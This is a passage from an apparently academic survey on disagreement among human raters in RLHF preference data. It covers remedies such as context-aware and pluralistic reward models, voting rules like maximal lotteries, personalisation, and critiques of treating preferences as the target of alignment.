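Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement comes from the difficulty of the tasks, not from different readings of the rules. They report that each of the five raters chose a different label on only about 1% of items, and take this as a sign that most items have some consensus.

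Rare five-way splits are poor evidence that a guideline is clear. If a sentence in the guideline has two readings and half of the raters adopt each, five raters will split three to two on 62.5% of the affected items and four to one on 31.25%, but they will never give five different labels. Three of the seven tasks have only two or three possible labels, so a five-way split can't occur in them.

The task with only two labels, which concerns the privacy of information about diseases, had the lowest agreement. Its Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.39, compared with 0.84 for a task that sorts bills into 31 categories. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if one label is much more common than the other, but the raters on this task did disagree on many items. Ke and colleagues report that 93.9% of the human labels matched at least one of the other four labels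 for the same item. With two possible labels, a label goes unmatched only when the raters split four to one. Each such split leaves one of five labels unmatched, so the remaining 6.1% of labels mean that about 31% of items split this way, and others may have split three to two. These splits could come from hard cases, a second reading of the guidelines that nobody raised in the pilot, or different views about privacy.

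A stronger test would have the same raters label the same items before and after the clarification. A second group should label the items twice under the old guideline, because people may change their labels just from seeing the items again. The developer can then compare how much disagreement falls in each group. It also helps to look at the affected items separately. If a new sentence about deflection reduces disagreement over deflection but not over follow-up questions, the old wording probably caused the disagreement over deflection.

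Even a large fall in disagreement doesn't show that raters share the same values. Suppose 40 of 100 raters mark responses as unsafe when the chatbot deflects a remark. The developer adds a rule that politely changing the subject counts as safe, and only four raters still mark deflections as unsafe. But when the developer asks the original 40 what they want the chatbot to do, 30 say it should object to the remark. The labels now nearly agree because the raters are following the rule, though 30 of them would still prefer a different response.

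The developer should ask two questions about each disputed item: what the guideline requires and what the rater would prefer. If raters answer the first question differently, the guideline is ambiguous or some of them have misunderstood it. If they agree on the first but give steady, different answers to the second, they hold different values. These questions distinguish Ben, who thinks the guideline forbids deflection, from Carla, who knows it does not but wishes it did. They would also have helped with the psychiatrists, whose rubric left open whether an answer needed a disclaimer.

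### Whether clarifying a guideline is a choice of values

This procedure assumes that a developer can clarify a guideline without taking sides. Oesterling and colleagues point out that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, because making a vague rule precise usually means choosing between values. They cite a principle in Claude's constitution about encouraging "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who made that wording precise would have to decide whose understanding of freedom and equality should count.

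A rule that deflection, a polite change of subject, is safe would also favour some raters' views over others'. If Millennials object to deflection more often than older people do, the rule would favour older people's views. In the protocol of Ke and colleagues, someone had to write the single answer that every rater received. A developer could present such an answer as a correction of unclear wording and so settle a moral dispute without the people who lost it noticing.

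The objection is strong for rules about deflection or equality and weak for simple instructions. When a developer tells raters to judge the chatbot's answer and ignore the user's remark, hardly anyone cares about keeping the other reading. Even this instruction reflects a decision about what the data are for, but Ana would probably accept it immediately. A developer can observe whether raters accept a clarification. If Ben says that he misread the rule and is happy with either version, his label came from the wording. If he says that the new rule is wrong, he shares Carla's view, which the unclear wording had hidden.

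The developer's choice of wording may express values even when the raters' disagreement did not. The cause of the disagreement still matters because it determines what the votes mean. If 70 raters mark an answer safe and 30 mark it unsafe because they read a sentence in the guideline in two ways, the split reflects how they read that sentence. Collecting more votes under the same guideline would only measure those readings more precisely. Once the developer changes the sentence, raters are answering a different question, and fitting a reward model to the old and new votes together would mix answers to both questions.

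Suppose 70% of raters prefer one response and 30% prefer the other. If they disagree because they interpreted the guideline differently, better instructions would resolve the split. If they understood the guideline alike but wanted different things, rewriting it could remove the minority's preference from the data without changing what those raters want. Someone would then have to decide whose wishes should count, and whoever wrote the guideline may not have the authority to decide that alone.

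Many real disagreements will involve both ambiguous guidelines and differing values. In the example with 100 raters, 36 of the 40 who objected to deflection changed their labels after the clarification, but 30 of the 40 still wanted the chatbot to object. Ambiguous wording explains most of the disagreement in the labels, while differing values explain most of the disagreement about what the chatbot should do. A developer who records both numbers can correct the labels and still see how many raters disagree with the clarified rule.

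## Choosing a remedy for each kind of disagreement

The remedy depends largely on why raters disagree. Developers can fix most task errors by improving the instructions and then relabelling. For non-attitudes, they can let raters abstain, and can drop or down-weight votes from raters who keep reversing themselves, although researchers have not yet tested whether this improves reward models. Disagreements caused by ambiguity or differing values take more work to address.

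| Remedy | When it fits | What it needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the missing context an input | Ambiguity | A record of the context, or a good guess | A wrong guess produces a wrong score |
| Ask each rater for two choices, or for the strength of one | Value diversity | Votes linked by an anonymous rater number, or graded votes | More effort per rater |
| Record response times | Value diversity, where the goal is average benefit | A timer | Confuses haste with strong preference |
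| Use another voting rule | Value diversity, where all users get the same model | A model of pairwise preferences | Ignores strength of preference |
| Keep several rewards | Value diversity, where several answers are acceptable | Several votes on each pair | Several models to train and run |
| Personalise | Value diversity, where users can safely get different answers | Some choices from every user | May reinforce each user's views |

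### Making the context an input

Prompts and guidelines are often ambiguous because they omit something that the rater then has to guess. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer first identify a context, such as a description of the user or a criterion, and then give it to the reward model along with the prompt and the answer.

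They justify this by splitting the reward model's error into two parts. Let $p(z\mid x)$ be the probability of context $z$ given the prompt $x$, and $\Delta_z$ the true advantage of one answer over another in that context. The true overall advantage is the average $\Delta=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\Delta_z$. With hats for the model's estimates,

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\;\le\;\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z|\;+\;\sum_z|\hat\Delta_z|\,\big|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)\big|.$$

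The first sum measures how badly the model judges answers when it knows the context, and the second how badly it guesses the context.

Suppose a user asks about Schrödinger's cat, and beginners and physicists are equally likely to ask. A simple explanation is better than a technical one by 2 for beginners and worse by 2 for physicists, so its true average advantage is 0. The model estimates these values well, at 1.8 and −1.9, but assumes that 80% of the users are beginners, so it estimates an average advantage of 1.06. In the bound, the errors in the two values contribute 0.15, and the error in the share of beginners contributes 1.11. Asking users whether they are beginners or physicists would therefore help far more than collecting more comparisons.

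To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the context determines which answer is better. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if the essay should cover nutrition and history, and the other if it should cover economics. People who checked samples agreed with at least 95% of the labels. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, partly on these examples, and measured how often it picked the preferred answer before and after fine-tuning.

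| Test | Original, no context | Original, with context | Fine-tuned, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples in which a criterion decides | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Examples from another team, with system prompts as context | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Human votes from Chatbot Arena, context guessed | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| The same votes, context written by a model that saw the vote | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

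The last two rows concern real users, who voted between answers on a public website. Contexts barely helped when GPT-4 guessed them from the prompt and the answers. They helped a lot when GPT-4 wrote them after seeing the vote, but those contexts may have given away the result. So there is good evidence that a reward model can use a context that someone supplies, but only weak evidence that a model can reliably work out the context on its own.

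Reward models also sometimes ignore context. When instructed to rate poor answers higher, the fine-tuned model still matched the ordinary human vote on 52% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and the original model on 65%. A model that followed the instruction would rarely have matched the vote.

One context can cover many prompts if it describes the user. For five invented users, the fine-tuned model predicted preferences correctly 53% of the time with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32 choices and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the true profiles, made the choices and inferred profiles from those choices, so real users may be harder to describe.

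Later work supplies the context in other ways. The judging prompt in *From Constitutions to Control* includes the text of a constitution, and personalised reward models replace the written profile with a few numbers fitted to a user's choices.

An ambiguous guideline can be handled similarly. If a developer adds a rule about deflection halfway through data collection, the reward model can take the guideline's version as an input with each vote. It can then learn from the old votes on matters the new rule did not affect, without mixing old and new votes on deflection.

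### Two choices from the same rater

When raters want different things, adding context won't make them agree, and the developer needs to know how their opinions are distributed. One anonymous choice per rater can't reveal this, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two choices per rater are enough.

Suppose answers vary in detail and warmth. In one population, half of the raters want detailed answers, half want brief ones, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, half want a warm tone, half want a plain one, and nobody cares about detail. Raters in each population compare two pairs of answers.

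- In the first pair, one answer is more detailed and equally much warmer than the other.
- In the second, one answer is more detailed but equally much cooler.

Each pair splits raters 50 to 50 in both populations. But in the first population, half of the raters choose the more detailed answer both times and half choose the briefer one both times. In the second, raters follow the tone, so everyone who chooses the more detailed answer in one pair chooses the briefer one in the other.

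One rater's judgments on two different pairs show which opinions go together, whereas the repeated judgments of the same pair that Saravanan and colleagues use show whether a rater's opinion is stable.

In the general model, a list of numbers $\theta$ of length 1 describes a rater, and an answer's utility is the product of $\theta$ and the answer's embedding. Let $Q_1(q)$ be the share of raters who choose the first answer when the two embeddings differ in direction $q$, and $Q_2(q_1,q_2)$ the share who choose the first answer in both of two pairs. Then, averaging over random directions,

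$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]=\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_1(q)\,q\big],\qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^{\top}]=\frac{1}{c^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_2(q_1,q_2)\,q_1q_2^{\top}\big],$$

where $c$ is a known constant that depends on the number of dimensions. The first formula gives the average rater, which is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. The second shows how raters spread around that average.

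The first formula is consistent with the proof that comparisons can't reveal average utility because it also assumes that every rater's preferences have the same overall strength and that the developer can produce a pair of answers differing in any chosen direction. Neither assumption holds exactly for real raters and text. If some raters care much more than others, the formula still gives them all the same weight.

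A developer who knows the spread of utilities can choose a goal other than the average. Ge and colleagues consider the average utility minus a multiple $\alpha$ of its standard deviation, which is similar to the low-quantile scoring in distributional preference learning. A very detailed answer might have an average utility of 0 in both populations, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. With $\alpha=0.5$, it scores −0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second, so the developer would avoid it only in the first, where people disagree about it.

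Ge and colleagues also prove that two choices per rater determine the whole distribution of raters. The number of raters required grows with the number of embedding dimensions, which can be in the thousands for a language model, so the result shows what is possible in principle but isn't a ready-made method.

A single graded choice can give the same information as two ungraded ones. If a pair differs only in detail and the interface asks whether the rater strongly prefers the more detailed answer, half of the first population will say yes and nobody in the second will. Many interfaces already collect such grades, so keeping them takes almost no extra effort. Halpern and colleagues also cite a result that asking raters for the best of three answers reveals far more than asking about pairs, again under assumptions about the structure of preferences.

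### Response times

If the developer only wants the average preference, recording how long each rater takes to choose may be enough. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover the average from one anonymous choice per rater.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. A rater's evidence starts at zero and moves randomly, with a steady drift $v$ equal to the rater's utility for the first answer minus that for the second. The rater chooses the first answer when the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and the second when it reaches $-b$. The chance of choosing the first answer is $\sigma(2bv)$, so if response times are ignored, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

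Let $z_i$ be 1 if rater $i$ chose the first answer and −1 otherwise, and let $t_i$ be the time taken. The estimate of the average preference is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_i z_i\,w_b(t_i),$$

where $w_b$ is the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every possible drift. With $b=1$, a choice made at time 0.25 has a weight of 3, one at time 0.5 a weight of about 1, one at time 1 a weight of about 0.16, and one at time 2 almost none. Suppose 60 raters choose answer A at time 1 and 40 choose B at time 0.5. The estimate is about $(60\times0.16-40\times1.01)/100\approx-0.31$, so B is better on average, although A wins the vote. Real times would vary within each group, but the weights would work in the same way.

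The developer doesn't know $b$ in advance, but the fastest responses reveal it. Let $\hat L(\lambda)$ be the average of $e^{-\lambda t_i}$, which for large $\lambda$ depends almost entirely on the shortest times. The further away the boundary is, the rarer very fast decisions are, whatever the raters prefer. Echenique and colleagues estimate

$$b\approx\frac{\log\hat L(\lambda)-\log\hat L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

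Using two values of $\lambda$ cancels the main source of error from using only one.

On simulated data, the method's error kept shrinking as choices accumulated, while a Bradley–Terry fit's error levelled off. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared estimates from anonymous samples with the average of models fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the method scored about 0.998 and the Bradley–Terry fit about 0.993 to 0.994, where 1 means the estimate has the same direction as that average. The improvement was consistent but small, because the Bradley–Terry fit was already close.

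Choosing between two sums of money is also much simpler than comparing two long answers. Raters spend much of their time reading, so a slow choice may mean only that the answers were long. The researchers discuss how to allow for time that isn't part of the decision, but reading time varies by pair and by person. The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so someone who clicks at random to finish quickly looks like someone with very strong views. Random clicks cancel out on average, but they add noise and distort the estimate of $b$. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times, so nobody can test the method on them without collecting new votes.

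### Choosing another voting rule

A developer who must give everyone the same model can replace Borda count with a rule based on head-to-head votes. Such rules need a way to deal with cycles, which can occur even when every rater is consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so each answer loses to another by a majority.

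The Borda counts are about 0.52 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.45 for C, so the fitted scores put B first. If the starting model produces all three equally often, then after ideal training at $\beta=30$ the model would produce B about 88% of the time, although 65% of raters prefer A.

The maximal lotteries rule assigns probabilities to the answers instead of picking one, so that the resulting mixture wins at least half of its comparisons with any other answer or mixture. When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two.

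| Answer | Margin between the other two | Probability | Mixture's win rate against this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C by 50 points | 50% | $0.5(0.50)+0.2(0.35)+0.3(0.60)=50\%$ |
| B | C beats A by 20 points | 20% | $0.5(0.65)+0.2(0.50)+0.3(0.25)=50\%$ |
| C | A beats B by 30 points | 30% | $0.5(0.40)+0.2(0.75)+0.3(0.50)=50\%$ |

B, the Borda winner, gets the lowest probability. A model that always gave B would lose 65% of its comparisons with one that always gave A, whereas the mixture has no such weakness. When there is a majority winner, the rule always picks it, so in the earlier three-answer example it would always give $a$, which also has the highest average benefit.

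Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to a language model. Instead of fitting a score, the developer trains a model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer, and then trains the language model to win as many comparisons as possible against its strongest opponent. In practice, the opponents are versions of the same language model. As in ordinary training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the same penalty applies to the opponent.

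The attraction is that maximal lotteries have the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per rater, $D(\eta)$, which is about $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Gölz and colleagues prove the upper bound in one step from the straight-line estimate used earlier for the Borda rule. Let $\pi$ be the maximal lottery and $x^*$ the answer with the highest average utility $U$. Since the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with $x^*$,

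$$0\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[p(x,x^*)\big]-\tfrac12\;\le\;\eta\big(\tfrac14U(\pi)-\ell\,U(x^*)\big),$$

which gives $U(x^*)\le D(\eta)\,U(\pi)$, without the square in the Borda rule's bound. At $\eta=4.6$, the worst case is 2.3, compared with at least 3.1 for the Borda rule.

The same argument applies when the language model must stay near its starting point, because the best model within the permitted distance is one of the opponents that Nash learning must not lose to. The guarantee therefore holds for any starting model and any choice of comparison pairs. In this setting, the distortion of ordinary RLHF can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

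The guarantee concerns the worst case, and the rule can still serve a minority badly. Like the Copeland rule, it favours an answer that 51% of raters put first and 49% put last, and it gives that answer all the probability. In the college-aid example, the model would never mention the grant. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the total probability that the answer and its copies get, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can affect the lottery however similar they are. When the raters' preferences form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may also get different answers by chance.

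### Keeping several rewards

Another option is to keep the disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern et al.) fits a small set of weighted reward models to raters' vote shares. The set is pairwise calibrated if the weights reproduce the vote shares on every pair. In the cycle above, three reward models that follow the three rankings, with weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, reproduce all the votes exactly, which no single set of scores could do.

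A small set of reward models is enough to match the population's preferences approximately. If we draw 25 raters at random and give each a reward model, the share of these models that prefer an answer differs from the population's share with a variance of at most $1/(4\times25)=0.01$, or a typical error of at most ten percentage points. Finding a set that matches perfectly is much harder, and there is a proof that no efficient method can do it in general unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

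Their practical method builds the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns from the raters' vote shares. Each later one learns from the errors that remain, and the method then readjusts all the weights. They trained sets of eight on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of two to four models were already better calibrated than any single ranking could be, and the improvement tapered off at about six.

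That comparison favours the sets somewhat. The single ranking counts as predicting 100% for its preferred answer, so a 60 to 40 split gives it a squared error of at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% for the pair and have no error. The result shows that a few reward models preserve disagreement that one ranking loses. It does not show that they predict vote shares better than an ordinary reward model.

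The developer can train one language model on each reward and use them in three ways.

- Show users a range of answers, or combine them into one statement.
- Use the model that best fits a preference that the user has stated.
- Pick a model at random for each request, in proportion to the weights.

Picking at random preserves variety in stories or images, but it is a poor way to answer a medical question. The researchers say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested subjects.

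They also show that removing reward models that disagree with the population unusually often doesn't reduce calibration much. This protects against strange or dangerous rewards. But the test measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is, so it may also remove the view of a small minority with a good reason to disagree.

A set of rewards can match the raters' votes on every pair and still get the share of first choices wrong. Suppose half of the raters rank $b$ over $a$ over $c$ and the rest rank $c$ over $a$ over $b$. Two equally weighted rewards that rank $a$ over $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $b$ over $a$ would be perfectly calibrated, yet half of the set's answers would be $a$, which no rater ranks first. Avoiding this requires asking raters to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

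### Personalised rewards

Personalisation gives each user a separate reward. Training a full reward model for everyone would take far too much data, so low-rank reward models share most of the work. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a version in which all users share a small number $K$ of basic reward functions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ and each user $n$ has a list of $K$ weights:

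$$r_n(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{n,k}\,v_k(y).$$

The developer fits the basic functions and the weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss and a dataset that records which rater made each choice. For a new user, the developer keeps the basic functions fixed and learns only the $K$ weights. Freedman cites work in which about ten comparisons were enough.

Suppose one basic function measures detail and another measures warmth. A detailed, cool answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and a brief, warm one scores 0 and 2. A user with weights of 0.9 for detail and 0.1 for warmth gives the detailed answer 1.8 and the warm one 0.2. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives them 0.4 and 1.6. Real basic functions rarely have such clear meanings. The original version doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't represent a user who dislikes detail when others like it. Freedman drops this restriction.

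Personal rewards can also be used to choose a shared answer. Freedman uses them as a jury, in which each juror's reward model ranks a set of candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer has to choose the rule openly, and anyone with access to the rankings can check the result. When values change, the developer collects choices from new people and fits only their weights on the existing basic functions. A concern that played no part in the original data would therefore be missing from the new rewards as well. So far, the jurors are simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and in these simulations the choice of jurors and voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

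The main objection to personalisation is that it may reinforce what each user already believes. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that it could narrow the information people receive, and they cite calls to limit it. The work on pairwise calibration keeps its set of rewards small partly for this reason. These are arguments about risk rather than measurements of harm, and how strong they are depends on what the developer personalises. Giving one user shorter answers than another is unlikely to mislead either of them, but giving a user answers that endorse a conspiracy theory because they prefer such answers would mislead them. A developer can reduce this risk by personalising length, tone and technical level while keeping one shared standard for factual accuracy and safety.

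### The cost of a wrong match

Remedies for value diversity treat every consistent disagreement as a preference worth keeping, which is a mistake when the disagreement comes from a misread instruction. Suppose a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and always picks the longer answer, but prefers short answers in everyday use. A low-rank model would quickly learn a large weight on length for this rater, and the chatbot would send them long answers.

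Keeping several rewards would spread the mistake to other users. If 30% of raters misread the guideline in this way, a pairwise-calibrated set would give about 30% of its weight to rewards that favour length. Picking among the models at random would then produce needlessly long answers to about 30% of requests, even though those raters may not prefer long answers. Clarifying the guideline in a sentence would have been a simpler fix.

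The opposite mistake is to tighten the guideline when raters understand it but want different things. In the earlier example of 100 raters, a new rule cut the number who marked deflection as unsafe from 40 to 4, although 30 still wanted the chatbot to object.

Suppose the same raters choose between an answer that deflects and one that objects. Before the rule, 60% of their choices favor deflecting, and the fitted score gap is 0.41. After it, 96% do, and the gap is 3.18. If the labels matched the raters' actual wishes, 70% would favor deflecting and the gap would be 0.85. Even at $\beta=1$, training on the new labels multiplies the odds of deflecting by 24, compared with 2.3 for labels that matched the raters' wishes.

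The reward model would be very confident about a dispute that the guideline's author had decided. A company may have good reasons for deciding it, such as wanting its chatbot to avoid lecturing users. It should then publish the rule as its own choice and report that 30 of the 100 raters wanted something else.

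## Judging a claim that a model is aligned with human preferences

A company that publishes its own rule on deflection can fairly use raters' votes to show that its chatbot follows company policy, but not that the chatbot does what people prefer. Claims about alignment often treat these as the same. According to *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), anyone who reads a score as alignment has to state what the score should measure and give evidence that it does.

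### Three meanings of the claim

The claim that a model is aligned with human preferences can mean any of the following.

- **Prediction claim:** the reward model predicts raters' choices.
- **Population claim:** the chatbot follows what some group of people collectively prefers.
- **Standard claim:** the chatbot follows a standard that the company hired raters to apply.

In the deflection example, 96% of choices favoured deflecting after the company added its rule. A reward model that always predicts deflection correctly predicts 96% of those choices, so the prediction claim holds. The standard claim also holds if the chatbot deflects as the rule allows. But only 70 of the 100 raters wanted the chatbot to deflect, so a population claim of 96% would be false.

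Judging a claim that a reward model predicts human preferences requires knowing how often raters agree with each other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports agreement of about 73% between raters. Suppose this figure describes independent choices between two answers. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be 84 to 16, and the best possible model would predict 84% of the votes. If they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would predict only 73%. A reward model with 73% accuracy could therefore match the best possible model or fall 11 points short of it.

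An accurate reward model is not enough to show that a language model is aligned with human preferences. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could closely reproduce how raters prioritise conflicting principles, but that RLHF did not necessarily pass those priorities on to the language model.

A claim that a model matches a population's preferences has to name the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why with an example of two equal-sized groups. In one group, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences predicts the overall 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

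Anyone making this claim also has to specify what it means for a model to follow a population. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model is asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets. It could describe the range of views people hold, argue from a priority the user names, or give each answer as often as the population does. Doing one of these well is not evidence that the model does the others well.

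The usual claim that a model is aligned with human preferences depends on a guideline that settles the cases raters judge. Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also weigh conflicting principles. Legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time to review and correct them, whereas a trained model can repeat a rater's unexplained choice in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which the alignment process creates a false impression that a system meets ethical standards.

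The four causes of disagreement affect these claims differently.

| Cause | Prediction claim | Population claim | Standard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task error | Careless errors limit accuracy, but a model can learn a shared misreading | Careless errors largely cancel out, but shared misreadings do not | Better instructions and new labels can restore it |
| Guideline ambiguity | Holds only for raters who read the guideline in the same mix of ways | The votes mix answers to different questions | There is no single standard to follow |
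| Value diversity | Limits accuracy, though a model can still predict vote shares | The result depends on the voting rule | Unaffected if raters apply rules that they dislike |
| Non-attitudes | Leave only noise or habits to predict | There is no preference to follow | Unaffected where the guideline decides the case |

If raters have no preference between two replies to a greeting, training on their votes can make one reply more common without aligning the model with anyone's preferences. The raters could still check whether each reply follows a rule against using the customer's first name.

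### What raters contribute

A company's reason for asking raters determines whether it should average, overrule or follow their votes. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's opinion. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide how the system should behave.

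Raters' judgments can be evidence that gives designers a reason to believe something, but if raters have authority, designers have a reason to act on their judgments even when they think the raters are wrong. Coyne compares raters with authority to a "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably also has to consent to their decisions.

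Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an answer harmful.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | What the 60 votes mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own labels | The designers would probably call it harmful, and can overrule the vote if not |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between raters | The answer is probably harmful if the raters are reliable |
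| Evidence about a community's opinion | A representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | About 60% of the community considers it harmful |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | The raters have made a decision, if 60% is enough under a fair rule |

Majority labels make most sense when raters are judging a matter of fact. If each of 25 raters is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the answer contains a common medical myth, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse.

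When ratings serve as evidence of a community's opinion, Coyne recommends keeping the vote share, since disagreement is part of the finding. When raters have the authority to decide how the model should behave, the choice of aggregation rule needs a moral argument. Majority rule is a common starting point, but a minority that loses every vote has less reason to accept it. A Bradley–Terry fit would, in this case, impose Borda count on people who never agreed to that rule. It suits extension, where raters stand in for the designers, reasonably well if they differ from the designers only by random error.

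Landmark papers use raters both as extensions of the researchers' judgment and as independent evidence. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guideline, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. All of this fits the first role. But they also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which Coyne reads as a search for independent evidence. Their instruction to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" did not specify whose idea of harm counted.

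For its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It also did not filter raters by agreement, which fits treating their ratings as evidence. Coyne notes that the researchers still discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel, which could have made the raters' judgments less independent. The clearest example of treating ratings as authoritative is a 2022 paper by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues on "jury learning", in which the user of a toxicity classifier chooses which groups of raters decide, and in what proportions.

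Coyne argues that combining extension with authority is self-defeating, because removing raters who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that would give the raters authority. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People may accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random. The worst case is a company that credits the public with decisions its own staff controlled. The raters then appear responsible for any harm, although the company still holds most of the responsibility.

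These classifications rely mainly on how researchers described their own work, and some are debatable. Coyne puts a DeepMind paper in the evidence category because its raters checked for violations of specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. But DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, so the raters could equally have been extending the designers' judgment. Coyne also suggests that unclear roles partly explain low agreement between raters. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving similar raters instructions that differ only in the role.

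Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities. Designers can decide on a chatbot's tone, experts can judge whether a drug dose is correct, a representative sample can report what the community finds offensive, and a body with authority can decide whether the chatbot should take sides on contested political questions. Coyne accepts that the company still has to weigh the results against one another, but points out that a single reward already contains unstated weights.

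### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences should be the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences change with context, reflection and other people's influence. The same person may want blunt criticism of a business plan and gentle comments on a eulogy. People also adapt their preferences to bad circumstances, such as addiction or oppression. A developer who wants to satisfy a person's preferences therefore needs some other standard to decide which ones count.

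Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rater who chooses the answer that better follows the instructions is judging how good it is as an answer of that kind, and might have no personal use for either answer. They conclude that such choices derive from standards such as helpfulness and are data for learning those standards. In their view, RLHF already aims at standards, and researchers are wrong to describe it as alignment with preferences.

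They also reject the main theoretical argument for adding preferences together, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that everyone holds the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

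$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x).$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's premises. People find some options impossible to compare, and weighing one person's utility against another's requires a moral argument that the theorem does not provide. Even if the premises held, the theorem would support a weighted sum of utilities, whereas the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks options by Borda count.

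The meaning of a vote also depends on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This vote would show what users enjoy, but not whether they think the model should be able to generate these stories once they consider the law and authors' interests.

One proposal replaces preferences with standards that suit a system's role and that the people it affects have negotiated. A good general assistant, for example, would not presume to know what a person wants, would leave hard choices to them, and would refuse to harm others. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with AI systems. An evaluator who measures only whether expressed preferences are satisfied therefore can't distinguish a chatbot that respects its users from one that has changed what they want.

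The confusion appears to be widespread. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They report that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% did not say what they meant by values, and 91% did not name a group whose values the model should follow. Only 29 papers gave the number of raters. The figures are approximate because the readers agreed on only 64% of their judgments about the size of the rater pool and 80% of those about whether a paper named a group.

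### Three replies

One reply is that aggregated choices are useful evidence even if they are not values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and describe preferences as proxies for values. The main issue is then how good the evidence is. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the usual reading of votes reasonable when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. They expect many comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse answers to meet these conditions. Votes on whether an answer is politically neutral are much less likely to meet them.

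Another reply is that some aggregation is unavoidable when many people use one model. Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can match everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would reduce the problem by having many systems with different standards, which works well when one person's choice of system barely affects anyone else. Having many systems does not help a hospital that needs one chatbot for all its patients. The hospital could negotiate a standard with patients and staff, but it would still need a procedure for settling disagreements.

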